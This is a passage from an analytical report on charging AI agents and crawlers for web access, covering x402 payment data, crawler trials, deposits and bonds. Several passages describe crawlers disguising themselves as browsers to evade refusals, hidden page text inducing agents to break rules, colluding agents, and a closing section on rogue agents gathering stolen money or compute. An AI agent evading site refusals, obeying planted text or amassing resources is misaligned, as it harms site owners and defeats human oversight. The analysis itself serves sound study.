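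### What the seller and others learn

In the table, the smallest workable price is the price at which fees take about a tenth of the payment, unless the scheme sets a minimum. Every seller also sees the agent's IP address.

| Scheme | What the seller learns about the payer | Who else learns of the payment | Smallest workable price | Can the payer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per crawl | The crawler's registered operator | Cloudflare | 1 cent, the minimum | Perhaps, since billing comes later |
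| terms.txt | The operator's web address | The settlement service | Depends on the settlement service | Depends on the settlement service |
| x402, one payment at a time | A wallet address | The facilitator and anyone reading the blockchain | About 1 cent | No |
| Amazon's scheme | A wallet address, and the operator if verified | AWS, Coinbase and anyone reading the blockchain | About 1 cent | No, but a failed page is free |
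| Monetization Gateway | A wallet address, and more if the seller requires it | Cloudflare, the facilitator and anyone reading the blockchain | About 1 cent | No |
| x402 with deferred settlement (proposed) | The web address that signed | Whoever keeps the account | A fraction of a cent | Perhaps, since billing comes later |
| Bajillion | An account key | The operator and the validators | $0.000001, as a design goal | No |

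Paying without an account can reveal more to the public than paying with one. With pay per crawl, Cloudflare knows which sites a crawler has paid, but other people don't. With x402, anyone can look up a wallet address and see which sellers it has paid, how much and when. If an agent uses one wallet for everything, and someone connects that wallet to its owner, the ledger becomes a partial record of what the owner reads about. The agent could use a new wallet for each site, but it would have to fund each one, and those transfers are public too.

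An agent that is anonymous to the seller may still be known to someone else. Papper's *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets* describes wallets that belong to a Cloudflare account. An agent paying from one can choose whether to show the seller a name, such as research.example.cloudflare.pay, but Cloudflare knows the account either way. This may suit many honest users, who want to avoid filling in a form at every site and don't mind one company knowing who they are.

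Stablecoin payments are final, so customers can't read a page and then cancel the payment, but buyers get less protection than they would with a card. O'Grady and Policharla argue that this is acceptable for tiny payments, because settling a dispute costs far more than the payment itself and a cheated buyer can simply avoid that seller in future. This is convincing for one bad page, but less so for an agent that buys a thousand pages from a site before anyone notices that they are all nonsense. A dishonest seller is also hard to avoid, because it can set up a new site as easily as a scraper can find a new address.

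### Does software remove the old objection to micropayments?

People have proposed tiny payments for web pages since the 1990s, and the best-known objection is that buyers must decide whether each purchase is worth its price. Szabo argued in *Micropayments and Mental Transaction Costs* (1999) that this effort doesn't shrink with the price. Even if payments were free and instant, most people wouldn't want to stop and consider whether an article was worth half a cent. Shirky made a similar case in *The Case Against Micropayments* (2000), adding that users prefer simple and predictable prices. Odlyzko (2003), in a paper with the same title, emphasised that people often choose a flat rate even when paying by use would cost less, and that sellers often earn more from bundles.

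Lohe and colleagues argue that an agent can make thousands of small payments that no person would want to approve one by one. The user sets a budget instead. Papper describes wallets with an allowance, a list of permitted sellers and a maximum size for each payment. An agent that reaches its limit has to ask a person for more. With $10 and a price of one cent per page, an agent could buy a thousand pages after a single human decision. If it malfunctions and keeps buying the same page, the user loses no more than $10.

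Software still has to spend something on deciding what to buy, although much less than a person does. If a model reads 1,500 tokens of search results and notes before choosing a page, the decision costs 0.015 cents at Claude Haiku 5.5's price, or 1.5 per cent of a one-cent purchase. For a payment of $0.000001, the smallest that O'Grady and Policharla consider, the decision would cost 150 times as much as the page. Szabo's argument therefore applies to agents too when prices are very low. At those prices, agents would need a fixed rule, such as buying anything below a certain price, which is how pay per crawl's *crawler-max-price* header works.

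A fixed rule saves thought but doesn't tell the agent whether a page is any good, and the agent, like a person, has to pay before it can read. If pages cost one cent each and half are useless, each useful page costs two cents. The user still has to set the budget and judge whether the agent spent it well, which may be harder than judging a single purchase because nobody will look through a thousand receipts. With software, most of Szabo's objection no longer applies to individual payments, but a smaller version of it still applies to the budget.

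It does less to address the preference for flat rates that Shirky and Odlyzko described. Someone who dislikes an unpredictable phone bill probably won't like an unpredictable bill from an agent. A company that offers agents could solve this by charging its customers a fixed monthly fee and paying the sites itself. It would then buy millions of pages and save money by opening an account and paying in bulk, as pay per crawl already allows. Payments that require no identity would matter most to people outside such arrangements, like the student with the home-made assistant, who buys too few pages for anyone to offer them an account.

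## When asked to pay, do AI agents pay?

Very few AI crawlers have paid when a site asked them to, and most of the money moved through x402 doesn't appear to come from AI agents. There is little evidence because few sites charge yet. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) reports that when pages were requested under the names of AI bots, 82 per cent of the refusals were 403s (Forbidden) and only 3.9 per cent were 402s (Payment Required). Cloudflare's pay per crawl was still in closed beta in December, and the company doesn't publish what crawlers pay through it, according to WotWP's *Can you charge AI bots for reading your site?* (2026).

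According to the crypto research firm Four Pillars, Cloudflare was sending more than a billion 402 responses a day before x402 existed, and bots largely ignored them because no standard specified how to pay. But Godberry Studios cautions that the billion includes ordinary payment messages from online shops, so the figure is weak evidence about AI crawlers.

### One site, 30 days, five payments

The clearest trial comes from a small content site in Japan, which charged AI crawlers one cent per article through x402 while people and ordinary search engines read for free. *I Made My Website Charge AI Crawlers with HTTP 402*, by the developer bykamo, reports that the site received 5,811 crawler requests and five payments from 14 May to 12 June 2026.

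| Name the crawler gave | Payments | Requests | Share of requests paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | 4 | 48 | 8.3% |
| ClaudeBot | 1 | 651 | 0.15% |
| Claude-SearchBot | 0 | 1,536 | 0% |
| PetalBot | 0 | 1,502 | 0% |
| Amzn-SearchBot | 0 | 444 | 0% |
| OAI-SearchBot | 0 | 337 | 0% |
| Others | 0 | 1,293 | 0% |
| All crawlers | 5 | 5,811 | 0.09% |

The five payments amount to one for every 1,162 requests. Many of those requests were for files no crawler would buy, including 1,575 for robots.txt, which gives a site's rules for crawlers, and 840 for the sitemap, which lists its pages. Only 1,633 were for articles. If all five payments were for articles, about one article request in 327 led to a payment.

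The figures for individual crawlers are much less reliable than the total. Bykamo highlights that GPTBot paid about 50 times as often as ClaudeBot, but warns that anyone can fake these names. A single developer testing an x402 program under OpenAI's name could have made all four GPTBot payments. The blockchain would show whether they came from one wallet, but bykamo doesn't report which wallets paid.

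The trial also missed unidentified agents. A scraper that identified itself as Chrome would have fetched the articles without paying, and bykamo would not have counted it. The named crawlers in the table mostly collect pages for training or search, so the trial provides little evidence about agents doing a task for a person. It also had no free period for comparison, so it can't show whether the price reduced crawling.

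An agent can make a payment if someone gives it the means. In *I Made My Website Charge AI Agents A Penny Per Page*, Mohanadasan (2026) reports watching Claude pay for a page. However, according to the site's own explanation, *Pay per crawl, live*, it takes payment on a test network, where the tokens have no monetary value. The demonstration shows that the software works, but not that anyone would let an agent spend real money this way.

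### How much of x402 comes from agents?

Because x402 payments usually settle on public blockchains, researchers can also add them up across all sellers. But *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that an x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain as any other USDC transfer that the payer has authorised in the same way. Researchers therefore count transfers submitted by known facilitators.

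TRM Labs, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, did this for three blockchains. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, reports a total of about $52.7 million across 198.9 million transactions since May 2025. Hodge then removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk flows from only one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. That left $25.62 million, about half the total.

A simple script can make x402 payments as easily as an AI agent can, and the records look identical. Hodge therefore used two tests to estimate a range for the agents' share. A wallet passed the permissive test if a facilitator submitted its payments, they averaged less than a dollar, and the amounts varied. To pass the strict test, it also had to keep up this pattern for months and either pay more than one seller or appear in a public registry of agents. Wallets that passed the permissive test accounted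 for about 7.5 per cent of the $25.62 million, or roughly $1.9 million over 16 months. Those that passed the strict test accounted for 0.6 per cent, or roughly $154,000.

These tests assume that an agent makes varied purchases while a script buys the same thing repeatedly. Hodge acknowledges that this may undercount agents, since many have a single purpose. An agent that bought only one-cent articles from bykamo's site would fail even the permissive test, because its payments never varied. Conversely, a script with no language model could pass both tests by calling several services at different prices.

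The payments also don't show who is responsible for an agent. An owner can claim a wallet in the registry, but most don't, and nobody verifies the claims. No person reviews a payment before it goes through. Hodge adds that the payments are too small to trigger checks based on value and too numerous for checks designed around human purchases.

### Money going round in circles

Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* They studied 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, the blockchain where most x402 payments take place. The payments totaled $44.1 million over the 280 days ending on 23 June 2026. The researchers checked whether the money ever reached someone outside the payer's own group of wallets, rather than whether the payer behaved like an agent.

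The researchers found that 21.2 per cent of payments were fictitious, meaning that a wallet paid itself or the money circulated in a closed loop. Another 63.8 per cent moved between wallets that they could link, usually because the same source had funded them. These payments may include a company's internal bookkeeping for real customers, so they aren't necessarily fake. The remaining 15 per cent went to a recipient with no visible link to the payer.

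In one group, a funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. The wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address, which returned 98 per cent of the money to the funder. This cost the group only $6,917, or about 0.02 cents per payment, because the facilitator paid the blockchain's fees. Public rankings listed x402 services by number of transactions, which gave people a reason to do this.

The largest lasting fall in payments began on 1 January 2026, the day the main facilitator started charging a fee for each payment. At Coinbase's fee of 0.1 cents per payment, the group's payments would have cost it another $31,600. The fall fits the earlier condition for deterrence, because a payment made only to inflate a count has a very low *v*, so a tiny price can stop it. But some of the biggest groups were winding down at about the same time, and Ling and colleagues don't separate the two causes.

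They put the total for independent payments between $187,861, which demonstrably reached services in x402's main catalogue, and $20.3 million, which is everything they couldn't prove fictitious. Wallets paying the catalogue's services tended to be busier at certain hours of the day, while the linked wallets were about equally active around the clock. The daily pattern suggests that people are behind at least some of the independent payments, whether or not an agent makes them.

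Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* compares three figures for AI agent payments over the same 30 days. Bloomberg had reported $24 million, citing x402's own website. Blockchain data showed about $3 million. Artemis, a data company, reduced that to $1.6 million by filtering out wash trading, in which someone trades with themselves to create the appearance of business. The larger gap is therefore between the reported figure and the unfiltered blockchain data.

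Outsiders can't check the filter properly because Artemis keeps its rules secret to stop projects from evading them. Four Pillars reports that in January 2026, 30 new wallets appeared on the Polygon blockchain and together made 1.93 million payments in two weeks, totalling only about $19,300. Nearly all were for exactly one cent and went to the same address, which handles payments from agents collecting data from X. The payments could have come from agents doing a regular job or from someone inflating the numbers. Artemis seems to have counted most of them as real, but Hodge's permissive test would have excluded them because the price never changed.

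| Source | Period | Starting total | After filtering | Interest in the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hodge, TRM Labs | May 2025 to September 2026 | $52.7 million | $25.62 million, of which $154,000 to $1.9 million looks agentic | Sells payment tracing |
| Ling and colleagues | 280 days, Base only | $44.1 million | $187,861 to $20.3 million independent | University researchers |
| Levine, a16z crypto, with Artemis's filter | 30 days | $24 million reported, $3 million on the blockchain | $1.6 million | Invests in crypto companies |

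Levine's low figure is more believable because a crypto investor would presumably prefer a large market. TRM traces payments, so it benefits if its other finding makes readers worry about not knowing who made a payment, and Hodge ends by calling for "agentic compliance". Still, x402 was designed to work without identifying the payer, so the finding doesn't depend much on TRM's word.

Spending shows no sign of steady growth. Artemis's adjusted figure fell from $5.15 million in November 2025 to $1.19 million in May 2026, according to CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back*. Hodge puts agents' spending at only about $5,000 to $11,000 a month during 2026.

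### Paying the scraper instead of the site

Some buyers pay a cent for a web page, but they pay a scraping company rather than the site that published it. Levine found that most x402 purchases were of developer tools, including Firecrawl, which sells web scraping at one cent per query. Firecrawl is also among 21 vendors in a report that Digiday describes in *New data shows publishers face growing AI bot, third-party scraper activity*. The report found that more than 70 companies were paying such vendors for publishers' content.

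A publisher that charges one cent therefore has to compete with scrapers that may charge the same and cover thousands of sites. If a scraper can pass as a person, it gets the page free and keeps the whole cent. This also makes bykamo's result harder to interpret, because a company whose crawler left without paying could still have bought the article from someone else.

Even an honest buyer may need to pay only once for many readers. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI answer different users' questions from the same stored copy of a page. OpenAI fetched a page again after about half an hour, xAI after more than a day, and Anthropic kept its copies for over three days. A site that charges one cent per fetch can't tell how many users each payment covers.

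### What crawlers do after a refusal

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has tried pay per crawl. In a February podcast, its engineer Josh Zhang said that some bots that used to receive a 403 stopped sending requests once they received a 402. Stack Overflow (2026) gave no figures for traffic or payments. Its product lead, Janice Manningham, still hoped the 402s would persuade the people behind the bots to provide payment details. The company sells licences to its data and was presenting the scheme jointly with Cloudflare, so both had reason to describe it favourably.

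Stack Overflow was already refusing to serve pages to the bots that left, so it probably saved some server capacity and lost no readers. It isn't obvious why a 402 would work when a 403 hadn't. The bots' operators may have programmed them to retry after a 403 but not after the less familiar 402. The bots may also have returned in disguise. Zhang said in the same conversation that scrapers increasingly run full browsers and imitate people well enough to trigger advertisements.

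There seem to be no published data from 2026 on whether crawlers that receive a 402 try again under another name. The nearest evidence concerns other kinds of refusal. Between September and November, Chen and colleagues tested the programs that AI services use to fetch a page when a user asks about it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's programs sent one request and stopped when they received a 403.

The program used by xAI behaved very differently, sending about six requests per question under browser names, from 7,774 addresses across some 1,260 networks. It did this even when the page was freely available, so the disguise wasn't a reaction to being refused. A site that charges bots by name would never have asked it to pay. A site owner who saw browser-like requests arrive just after a 402 response could easily mistake this normal behaviour for evasion.

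Bots can also ignore a site's restrictions without changing their names. TollBit, which sells tools for charging crawlers, found that about 15 per cent of identified AI page fetchers reached pages that European sites had placed off limits in robots.txt, according to PPC Land. But robots.txt is only a request, while a server that sends a 402 withholds the page. The best-known accusation of switching names came in August 2025, when Cloudflare said Perplexity was using undeclared crawlers to evade no-crawl rules, in a post that Marro and colleagues cite. Perplexity denied it, and the dispute was about blocking, not payment.

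Godberry Studios, which sells scrapers, points out that charging for access gives scraper operators a new reason to hide. An operator that can't afford the fee has more to gain from making its scraper look like a human visitor.

### Telling the explanations apart

Most of the crawlers that didn't pay bykamo probably had no wallet, though one cent may have been too expensive for some. Even an agent with a wallet may need its user's permission to pay. CryptoSlate reports that a tool launched in May for connecting agents to Base accounts requires the user to approve every payment. If the user's time is worth $25 an hour, the 5 to 15 seconds this takes are worth 3 to 10 cents, several times the price of the article.

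To find out why crawlers leave, a site could randomly assign new pages to be free, blocked with a 403, or priced at 0.1 cents, one cent or ten cents. It would need to track each visitor without relying on the name it gives. Chen and colleagues tracked visitors by giving each service a web address with a different tag, then watching for requests to that address. A site could similarly give each crawler a sitemap with unique links. If a crawler received a 402 at one of these links and a visitor claiming to be Chrome later requested the same link from a home connection, someone had probably passed it on.

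The site would also have to record the wallet and time of each payment, and put an unguessable code in the text of each page. The researchers could later ask AI services for the codes to find out whether those services had obtained the pages another way.

| Explanation | What the trial would record |
|---|---|
| The price is too high | More payments at 0.1 cents than at one or ten cents |
| The crawler can't pay | No payments at any price, and the same behaviour after a 402 as after a 403 |
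| The agent needs approval | Payments that arrive after a delay, or only when the owner has set a budget in advance |
| The crawler switches names | More requests under new names for priced pages than for free ones |
| The operator buys a copy elsewhere | An AI service knows the code, although the crawler assigned that link never obtained the page |

The free pages are needed to detect evasion, because xAI's requests would look suspicious even when nothing is charged. Researchers also can't tell from a site's records whether a stranger's crawler has a wallet. To know which agents can pay, they would have to run their own agents on the same tasks and give only some of them a wallet with real money and permission to spend it.

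Such a trial would need far more traffic than bykamo's site receives. If one article request in 327 leads to a payment at one cent, detecting even a doubling of that payment rate at a lower price would take roughly 7,700 article requests at each price. That is almost five months of bykamo's crawler traffic per price. The trial would probably need more, because requests from the same crawler aren't independent.

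## What does a refundable deposit add to a fee?

An honest agent pays the same fee as a dishonest one. But an honest agent gets a deposit back, so most of the cost falls on agents that misbehave, as long as someone can tell which ones do. Economists often call a deposit a bond, while blockchain developers call it a stake and call its forfeiture *slashing*.

### When a deposit deters

Let *D* be the deposit, *v* the value of the abuse to the abuser, and *q* the chance that the site catches the abuser and takes the deposit. The abuser expects to lose *qD*, so the deposit deters abuse when

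*qD* > *v*.

As with a fee, this assumes the abuser is risking its own money. It also assumes the abuser knows *q*, because someone who wrongly expects to get away with it will go ahead anyway.

An honest agent bears two costs. It loses the interest its money could have earned, at a rate *r* for a time *t*, and it runs a risk *w* that the site will take the deposit by mistake. Its expected cost is

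*rtD* + *wD*.

If abusing a forum account is worth $5 and the site catches one abuser in five, a deposit must be more than $25 to deter abuse. At 5 per cent a year, locking up $25 for 30 days costs about 10 cents, and a 1 per cent risk of wrongful forfeiture costs 25 cents. An honest member therefore expects to lose about 35 cents, whereas a fee that deterred the same abuser would cost every member more than $5.

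The smallest deposit that deters is *v*/*q*, so the honest agent's cost is at least

(*v*/*q*)(*w* + *rt*).

Interest is usually a small part of the cost, so the cost depends mainly on *w*/*q*, the false-alarm rate divided by the detection rate. In the example, this ratio is one-twentieth. If the site flagged honest agents as often as abusers, the ratio would be one, and an honest agent would expect to lose as much as it would pay under a fee. The advantage of a deposit over a fee therefore depends on how well the site can tell abusers from honest agents.

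A deposit can sometimes work where no fee would. On the recipe site's forum, a fee that deterred a fraudster expecting to make $50 would drive away nearly everyone else. At the same detection rate, a deposit would have to exceed $250, but an honest newcomer's expected cost would be only about $3.50. Many newcomers would still refuse to leave $250 with a recipe site, and some wouldn't have the money.

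A deposit deters an agent much less if the agent keeps to the rules. Suppose PatronView allowed each visitor ten pages a week for a $1 deposit. A scraper could copy all 1.5 million pages in 30 days by using 35,000 identities, without any of them exceeding the limit. It would have to put up $35,000, but would get it all back and lose only about $144 in interest. A fee of 0.2 cents per page would cost it $3,000.

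### Why newcomers pay when names are free

Free identities leave honest newcomers worse off even where nobody charges a fee. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) model an online community whose members meet in random pairs and each choose to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 point each and two cheats get nothing. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see how each name has behaved, but a member can take a new name at any time for free. In each round, newcomers replace a share α of the members.

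If names were permanent, members could punish anyone who had cheated in the previous round, and nearly everyone would cooperate. When names are free, a cheater can return as a newcomer. Members could threaten to stop all cooperation after any betrayal, but then one malicious member or one accidental mistake would end cooperation for everyone.

The alternative is for newcomers to "pay their dues". Established members cheat newcomers some of the time, and newcomers put up with it. Anyone who changes names has to pay the dues again, so established members have a reason to behave. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large community with occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement can do noticeably better than an average of

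1 − α/(2 − α)

points per round. If a tenth of the members leave each round, this is 0.947, about 5 per cent less than full cooperation would give. Newcomers to an online market for *Magic* playing cards paid dues of this kind by having to send their card first. The long puzzles that Liu and Camp proposed for unknown email senders are similar, except that nobody receives what the newcomer spends.

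An entry fee makes the dues explicit, so members can trust newcomers from the start. The money isn't wasted, because someone receives it. But a fee affects rich and poor members differently. In Friedman and Resnick's example, a given sum matters a hundred times less to wealthy members than to poor ones. Cheating once gains a member 1 point, so a fee for a new name deters a wealthy member only if it is worth more than 1 point to them, which makes it worth more than 100 points to a poor member. A poor member who stays for ten rounds gains only about 10 points in all, so they would never pay it. The best fee may exclude some honest people and still fail to deter the wealthiest cheats.

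A deposit is easier than a fee on the poor member, who gets it back, but it has to be just as large to deter the wealthy one. Friedman and Resnick mention bonds in a footnote and point out that a fee, unlike a bond, doesn't need a central authority to judge behaviour. They prefer a third solution, in which an intermediary checks who each person is and certifies one pseudonym per community without seeing it. Like the anonymous credentials that Rescorla and Barnes propose for bots, this hides the person's identity from the community, but someone still has to check that identity first.

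### Two deposits for email

Bonded Sender, a scheme from the email company IronPort, let bulk mailers past spam filters if they put up a cash bond. eWeek's *Pre-Approval for Mass E-Mailers on Tap* described the plan before its launch. A neutral party would hold the bond, and money deducted for recipients' complaints would go to an anti-spam nonprofit.

*How Microsoft's Deal with Ironport's Bonded Sender Affects Bulk Emailers* (Roberts, 2004) reports that, by May 2004, a company sending five million messages a month could expect to pay a $750 application fee and $2,000 a year, and to post a $1,000 bond. Once complaints exceeded one per million messages, each complaint cost $20. About 50 companies, including Amazon, had joined Bonded Sender. Bonds ranged from $250 to $4,000 or more, although *NAI Links With IronPort's Bonded Sender Program* (Internet News, 2003) had given a minimum of $50,000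 for high-volume senders.

If one recipient in a thousand had complained about a mailing, the penalty would have averaged about 2 cents per message, 20 times the 0.1 cents that Laurie and Clayton thought a spammer might charge. But the sender could lose no more than its $1,000 bond. Five million spam messages at 0.1 cents each would bring in $5,000, so the bond alone would not have kept a determined spammer out.

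Bonded Sender also required applicants to meet strict standards and show a history of good sending before they posted a bond, according to Microsoft (2004), which adopted the scheme for its email services. TRUSTe, a privacy organisation, monitored complaints and checked that members kept to the standards.

Return Path, an email services company, bought the scheme and in April 2006 dropped the bond while tightening the standards (Gupta, 2006, *Return Path Drops Bond Requirement*). An investor in the company wrote in *Sender Score Certified* that the new version relied mainly on a database of senders' behaviour, with more than 60 measurements for each address. This suggests that a bond adds little once someone can watch identified senders over time. The evidence is weak, because Return Path was selling a reputation service and there seem to be no published complaint rates from before and after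 the change.

Bonded Sender had a central judge. Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006), in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, would let each recipient decide instead. A recipient announces an *attention bond*, φ, that a stranger must post with a first message. After reading the message, the recipient either keeps the bond or returns it. If the recipient keeps it with probability *p*, the sender expects to pay

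*b* = *p*φ.

Suppose a sender must post a $1 bond, which the recipient can keep or return. An old friend who would lose the bond one time in 50 expects to pay 2 cents, while an advertiser who would lose it four times in five expects to pay 80 cents. Senders know what their messages contain, so they can estimate this cost before deciding whether to write. The recipient can exempt a welcome sender from future bonds.

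Loder and colleagues compare the bond with a flat tax on messages and with an imaginary perfect filter. Under some conditions, the bond does better than even the filter. For example, an advertisement might be worth $3 to the sender and take up 10 cents' worth of the recipient's attention. The filter would block it. If the recipient instead reads it and keeps a $1 bond, the recipient gains 90 cents and the sender gains about $2, but the bond is then working as a payment.

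A bond that the recipient always kept would be an ordinary fee. Loder and colleagues suggest several reasons for recipients to return bonds. Returning a bond signals that the recipient wants to hear more, and a reputation for returning bonds attracts senders who couldn't afford to lose them. Recipients may also compete for senders' attention, and two people who expect to write often can avoid the trouble of posting bonds. A website that wanted agents to come back would have similar reasons to return their bonds, but these would be weaker if an unidentified agent visited once and told nobody how the site treated it.

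In *Attention Bonds* (2008), the email expert John R. Levine objects that criminals would trick people into writing to them and then collect the bonds. A website owner might trick agents even more easily, for instance by hiding text on a page that induces an agent to break a rule. Levine also argues that a bond system needs good authentication to move money between the right people, and that good authentication would allow simpler remedies for spam, such as reputation systems. The later history of Bonded Sender supports this. But a blockchain can now return money to a wallet without anyone knowing who owns it, so a deposit no longer depends on authentication in the same way.

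### A deposit that needs no judge

A *rate-limiting nullifier* is a cryptographic technique that lets a server detect when an anonymous visitor exceeds a limit. In *ZK API Usage Credits* (2026), Crapis and Buterin proposed using it to sell anonymous access to AI models. In one example, a user deposits $100 in USDC and makes 500 queries, and the provider can't tell which queries came from the same user.

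The money goes into a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that can hold funds. The agent picks a secret number *k*, and the contract records a hash of it. Each request uses up a numbered ticket, *i*, starting from zero. The agent attaches a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here it shows that the agent's secret matches one of the recorded deposits, and that the deposit covers every ticket so far:

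(*i* + 1)*C* ≤ *D* + *R*,

where *C* is the most that one request can cost and *R* is the total refunded for requests that cost less. With $100, a maximum of 20 cents and no refunds, the agent has 500 tickets.

To prevent an agent from using a ticket twice, each request must also include one point on a straight line:

*y* = *k* + *ax*.

The slope *a* is a hash of the secret and the ticket number, and *x* is a hash of the message. One point doesn't reveal the secret, but two points on the same line do. Suppose the secret *k* is 7 and *a* is 3. A message with *x* = 2 gives *y* = 13, and a second message with the same ticket and *x* = 5 gives *y* = 22. Anyone who sees both can calculate the slope, (22 − 13)/(5 − 2) = 3, and then the secret, 13 − 3 × 2 = 7. In practice, the numbers would be enormous. Each request also carries a hash of *a*, the nullifier, so the server can detect a reused ticket.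 Whoever works out the secret can claim the deposit.

In the deposit model's terms, *q* is close to one and *w* is close to zero. An honest agent could still lose its deposit by accident, perhaps by crashing, restarting from an old backup and reusing a ticket for a different message. A commenter on the proposal argues that bonded limits would be most useful for free services, because a spammer would have to lock up money for every account. A site could use a bonded limit to enforce the ten-page quota without learning who its readers are.

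But the arithmetic only counts requests and can't detect fraud or spam, so Crapis and Buterin add a second deposit, the *policy stake*. If the provider decides a request broke its rules, for example by asking for instructions to build a weapon, it can have the contract destroy this stake but can't keep the money. The contract publishes the request's nullifier and any evidence the provider attaches, so outsiders can see how often the provider does this. It isn't clear from the original proposal how the contract would find the right stake, because the nullifier is designed to hide which deposit the request came from.

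Replies to *ZK API Usage Credits* raise several other problems. A user could claim their own deposit after using the service but before the provider collected its payment, so one commenter suggests delaying these claims. A former Hugging Face engineer warns that the provider could still link a user's requests by the length and timing of the model's answers. Another reply points out that the deposit is a public transaction, which may be traceable to a person through an exchange's records. Developers who built a demonstration left out the anonymous rate limit and the forfeiture because these would have made it slower and more complex.

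### Stakes in agent registries

An agent could also place one deposit in a shared registry and show it to many sites. Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, the best-known standard for registering agents on a blockchain, lets anyone register an agent without a deposit. The standard describes three registries, for identities, for feedback from clients and for independent checks of an agent's work. Only the third involves stakes. The people who check an agent's work may risk money on their verdicts, and the standard leaves the rules for penalising them to other protocols. In June 2026, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found no working deployment of the third registry on the main networks it covered.

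In the forum discussion of *ERC-8004*, one participant says that a small bond provides too little security without a way to check claims and settle disputes, and that no single bond rule would suit every use. Some developers are adding stakes separately. Another participant describes a registry that requires a stake to register and a waiting period before withdrawal.

*AgentValve* (2026) cites measurements by Xiong and colleagues showing that, under free registration, feedback rarely comes with any declared evidence of a transaction and manipulating a reputation score costs very little. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) reports that the same researchers found many registrations were placeholders for inactive agents. A $1 stake would do little to deter placeholders, because it costs only 5 cents a year at 5 per cent interest and an inactive agent never forfeits it.

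Proposals for whole economies of agents often include deposits, but usually give less detail on how to decide when an agent should forfeit one. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests "compute bonds", in which agents put up processor time or model credits and lose them if they break a contract. It leaves the detailed design to future work. In *Breaking the Secret* (2026), agents working together in a shared system each lodge an "honesty deposit". The system's manager can confiscate an agent's deposit for collusion and use the money to reward agents that report others. The agents must provide verifiable identity information when they register.

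*Tempting the Agent* (2026) models an agent that earns more business as its reputation grows but could cheat once for a large gain. A larger stake reduces the temptation but also makes honest work more expensive. There seem to be no published trials in which a website took deposits from unidentified agents, so nobody knows how large either effect would be.

### Who decides, and who gets the money?

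One contributor to the *ERC-8004* discussion proposes a registry of incidents in which anyone who reports an agent must post a bond. If someone challenges the report by posting their own bond, an outside arbitrator decides the dispute and the winner takes both bonds.

| Deposit | What forfeits it | Who decides | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonded Sender | Too many complaints | Recipients, with TRUSTe monitoring | A nonprofit |
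| Attention bond | An unwelcome message | The recipient | The recipient |
| Nullifier deposit | Using a ticket twice | Anyone who does the arithmetic | Whoever proves it |
| Policy stake | Breaking the provider's rules | The provider | Nobody |
| Honesty deposit | Collusion or breaking service rules | The system's manager | Agents that report others |
| Incident bond | Losing a dispute | An outside arbitrator | The winner |

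A site owner who keeps forfeited deposits has a reason to make false accusations. An owner holding $25 from each of 1,000 agents could accuse them all, take the $25,000 and close the site. Destroying forfeited deposits removes this motive, but it also leaves the owner without compensation for real damage and with less reason to spend money on catching abusers, which could lower *q*. It also doesn't stop an owner who dislikes agents from accusing them falsely. Rewarding informers gives them a motive to invent abuse as well as to look for it.

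An appeal could correct some mistakes. For high-value commitments, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that agreements name arbitrators, standards of evidence and cancellation periods in advance, and cautions that people can undo a deal only at human speed. Human review may cost too much for small deposits. If someone paid $25 an hour spends 15 minutes on an appeal, the review costs $6.25, which is a quarter of a $25 deposit but more than six times a $1 deposit. Appealing may also require an anonymous user to give up their anonymity. A commenter raises this objection to Crapis and Buterin's refunds, which the provider calculates, and it seems to apply equally to the policy stake.

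### Harm that comes late or exceeds the deposit

If the site discovers abuse only after it has returned the deposit, the abuser loses nothing. Holding deposits for longer would catch more abuse, but it would lower honest agents' costs only if the deposit could shrink enough to offset the extra interest. In the $5 example, suppose waiting 90 days instead of 30 raised the detection rate from 20 to 40 per cent, with no more false alarms. The site could halve the deposit to $12.50, and the honest agent's expected cost would fall from 35 to 28 cents. If waiting a full year raised detection only to 50 per cent, the deposit would fall to $10, but the expected cost would rise to 60 cents.

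An agent might also behave well until it gets its deposit back and then commit fraud. The site could prevent this by keeping the deposit for as long as the account is open and for a while afterwards. This makes more sense for a forum account than for reading pages, because a competitor might use a copied database months later, and the site's owner might never find out which visitor copied it.

The harm can also exceed the deposit. As with a fee, this doesn't necessarily weaken deterrence, but the victims still need compensation. If an agent with a $25 deposit sends messages that defraud forum members of $5,000, the deposit covers 0.5% of their losses.

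*Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes holding an agent's fee in escrow until the work passes a check. For tasks in which the agent handles a user's money, the service provider would also post collateral, and the user could buy cover from an underwriter. This arrangement is modeled on the performance bond in construction, where an insurer pays if the contractor fails to finish. But an underwriter would probably want to know who operates the agent, so cover for an unattested agent might be expensive or unavailable.

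The other approach is to limit how much harm an agent can do. *AgentValve* limits how much honest agents will risk on a group of strangers, however many identities the strangers create. The recipe site could let new accounts message only a few members a day. If this cut a fraudster's expected gain from $50 to $2, the deposit needed at a 20 per cent detection rate would fall from $250 to $10.

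## Does a price deter a rogue agent that has stolen money or computing power?

A price deters thieves less than it deters people spending their own money, and how much less depends on what else the thieves could do with what they stole. The condition *c* > *v* assumes that an actor compares the price with the gain and pays with its own money. Either assumption can be false for a rogue agent. An agent that strays from its task because of a malfunction may not make the comparison at all, and it usually has no wallet. Criminals who run an agent compare carefully but pay with other people's money. An agent with its own aims might gather money and computing power to pursue them, and might value both differently than a person would.

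### Agents that stray

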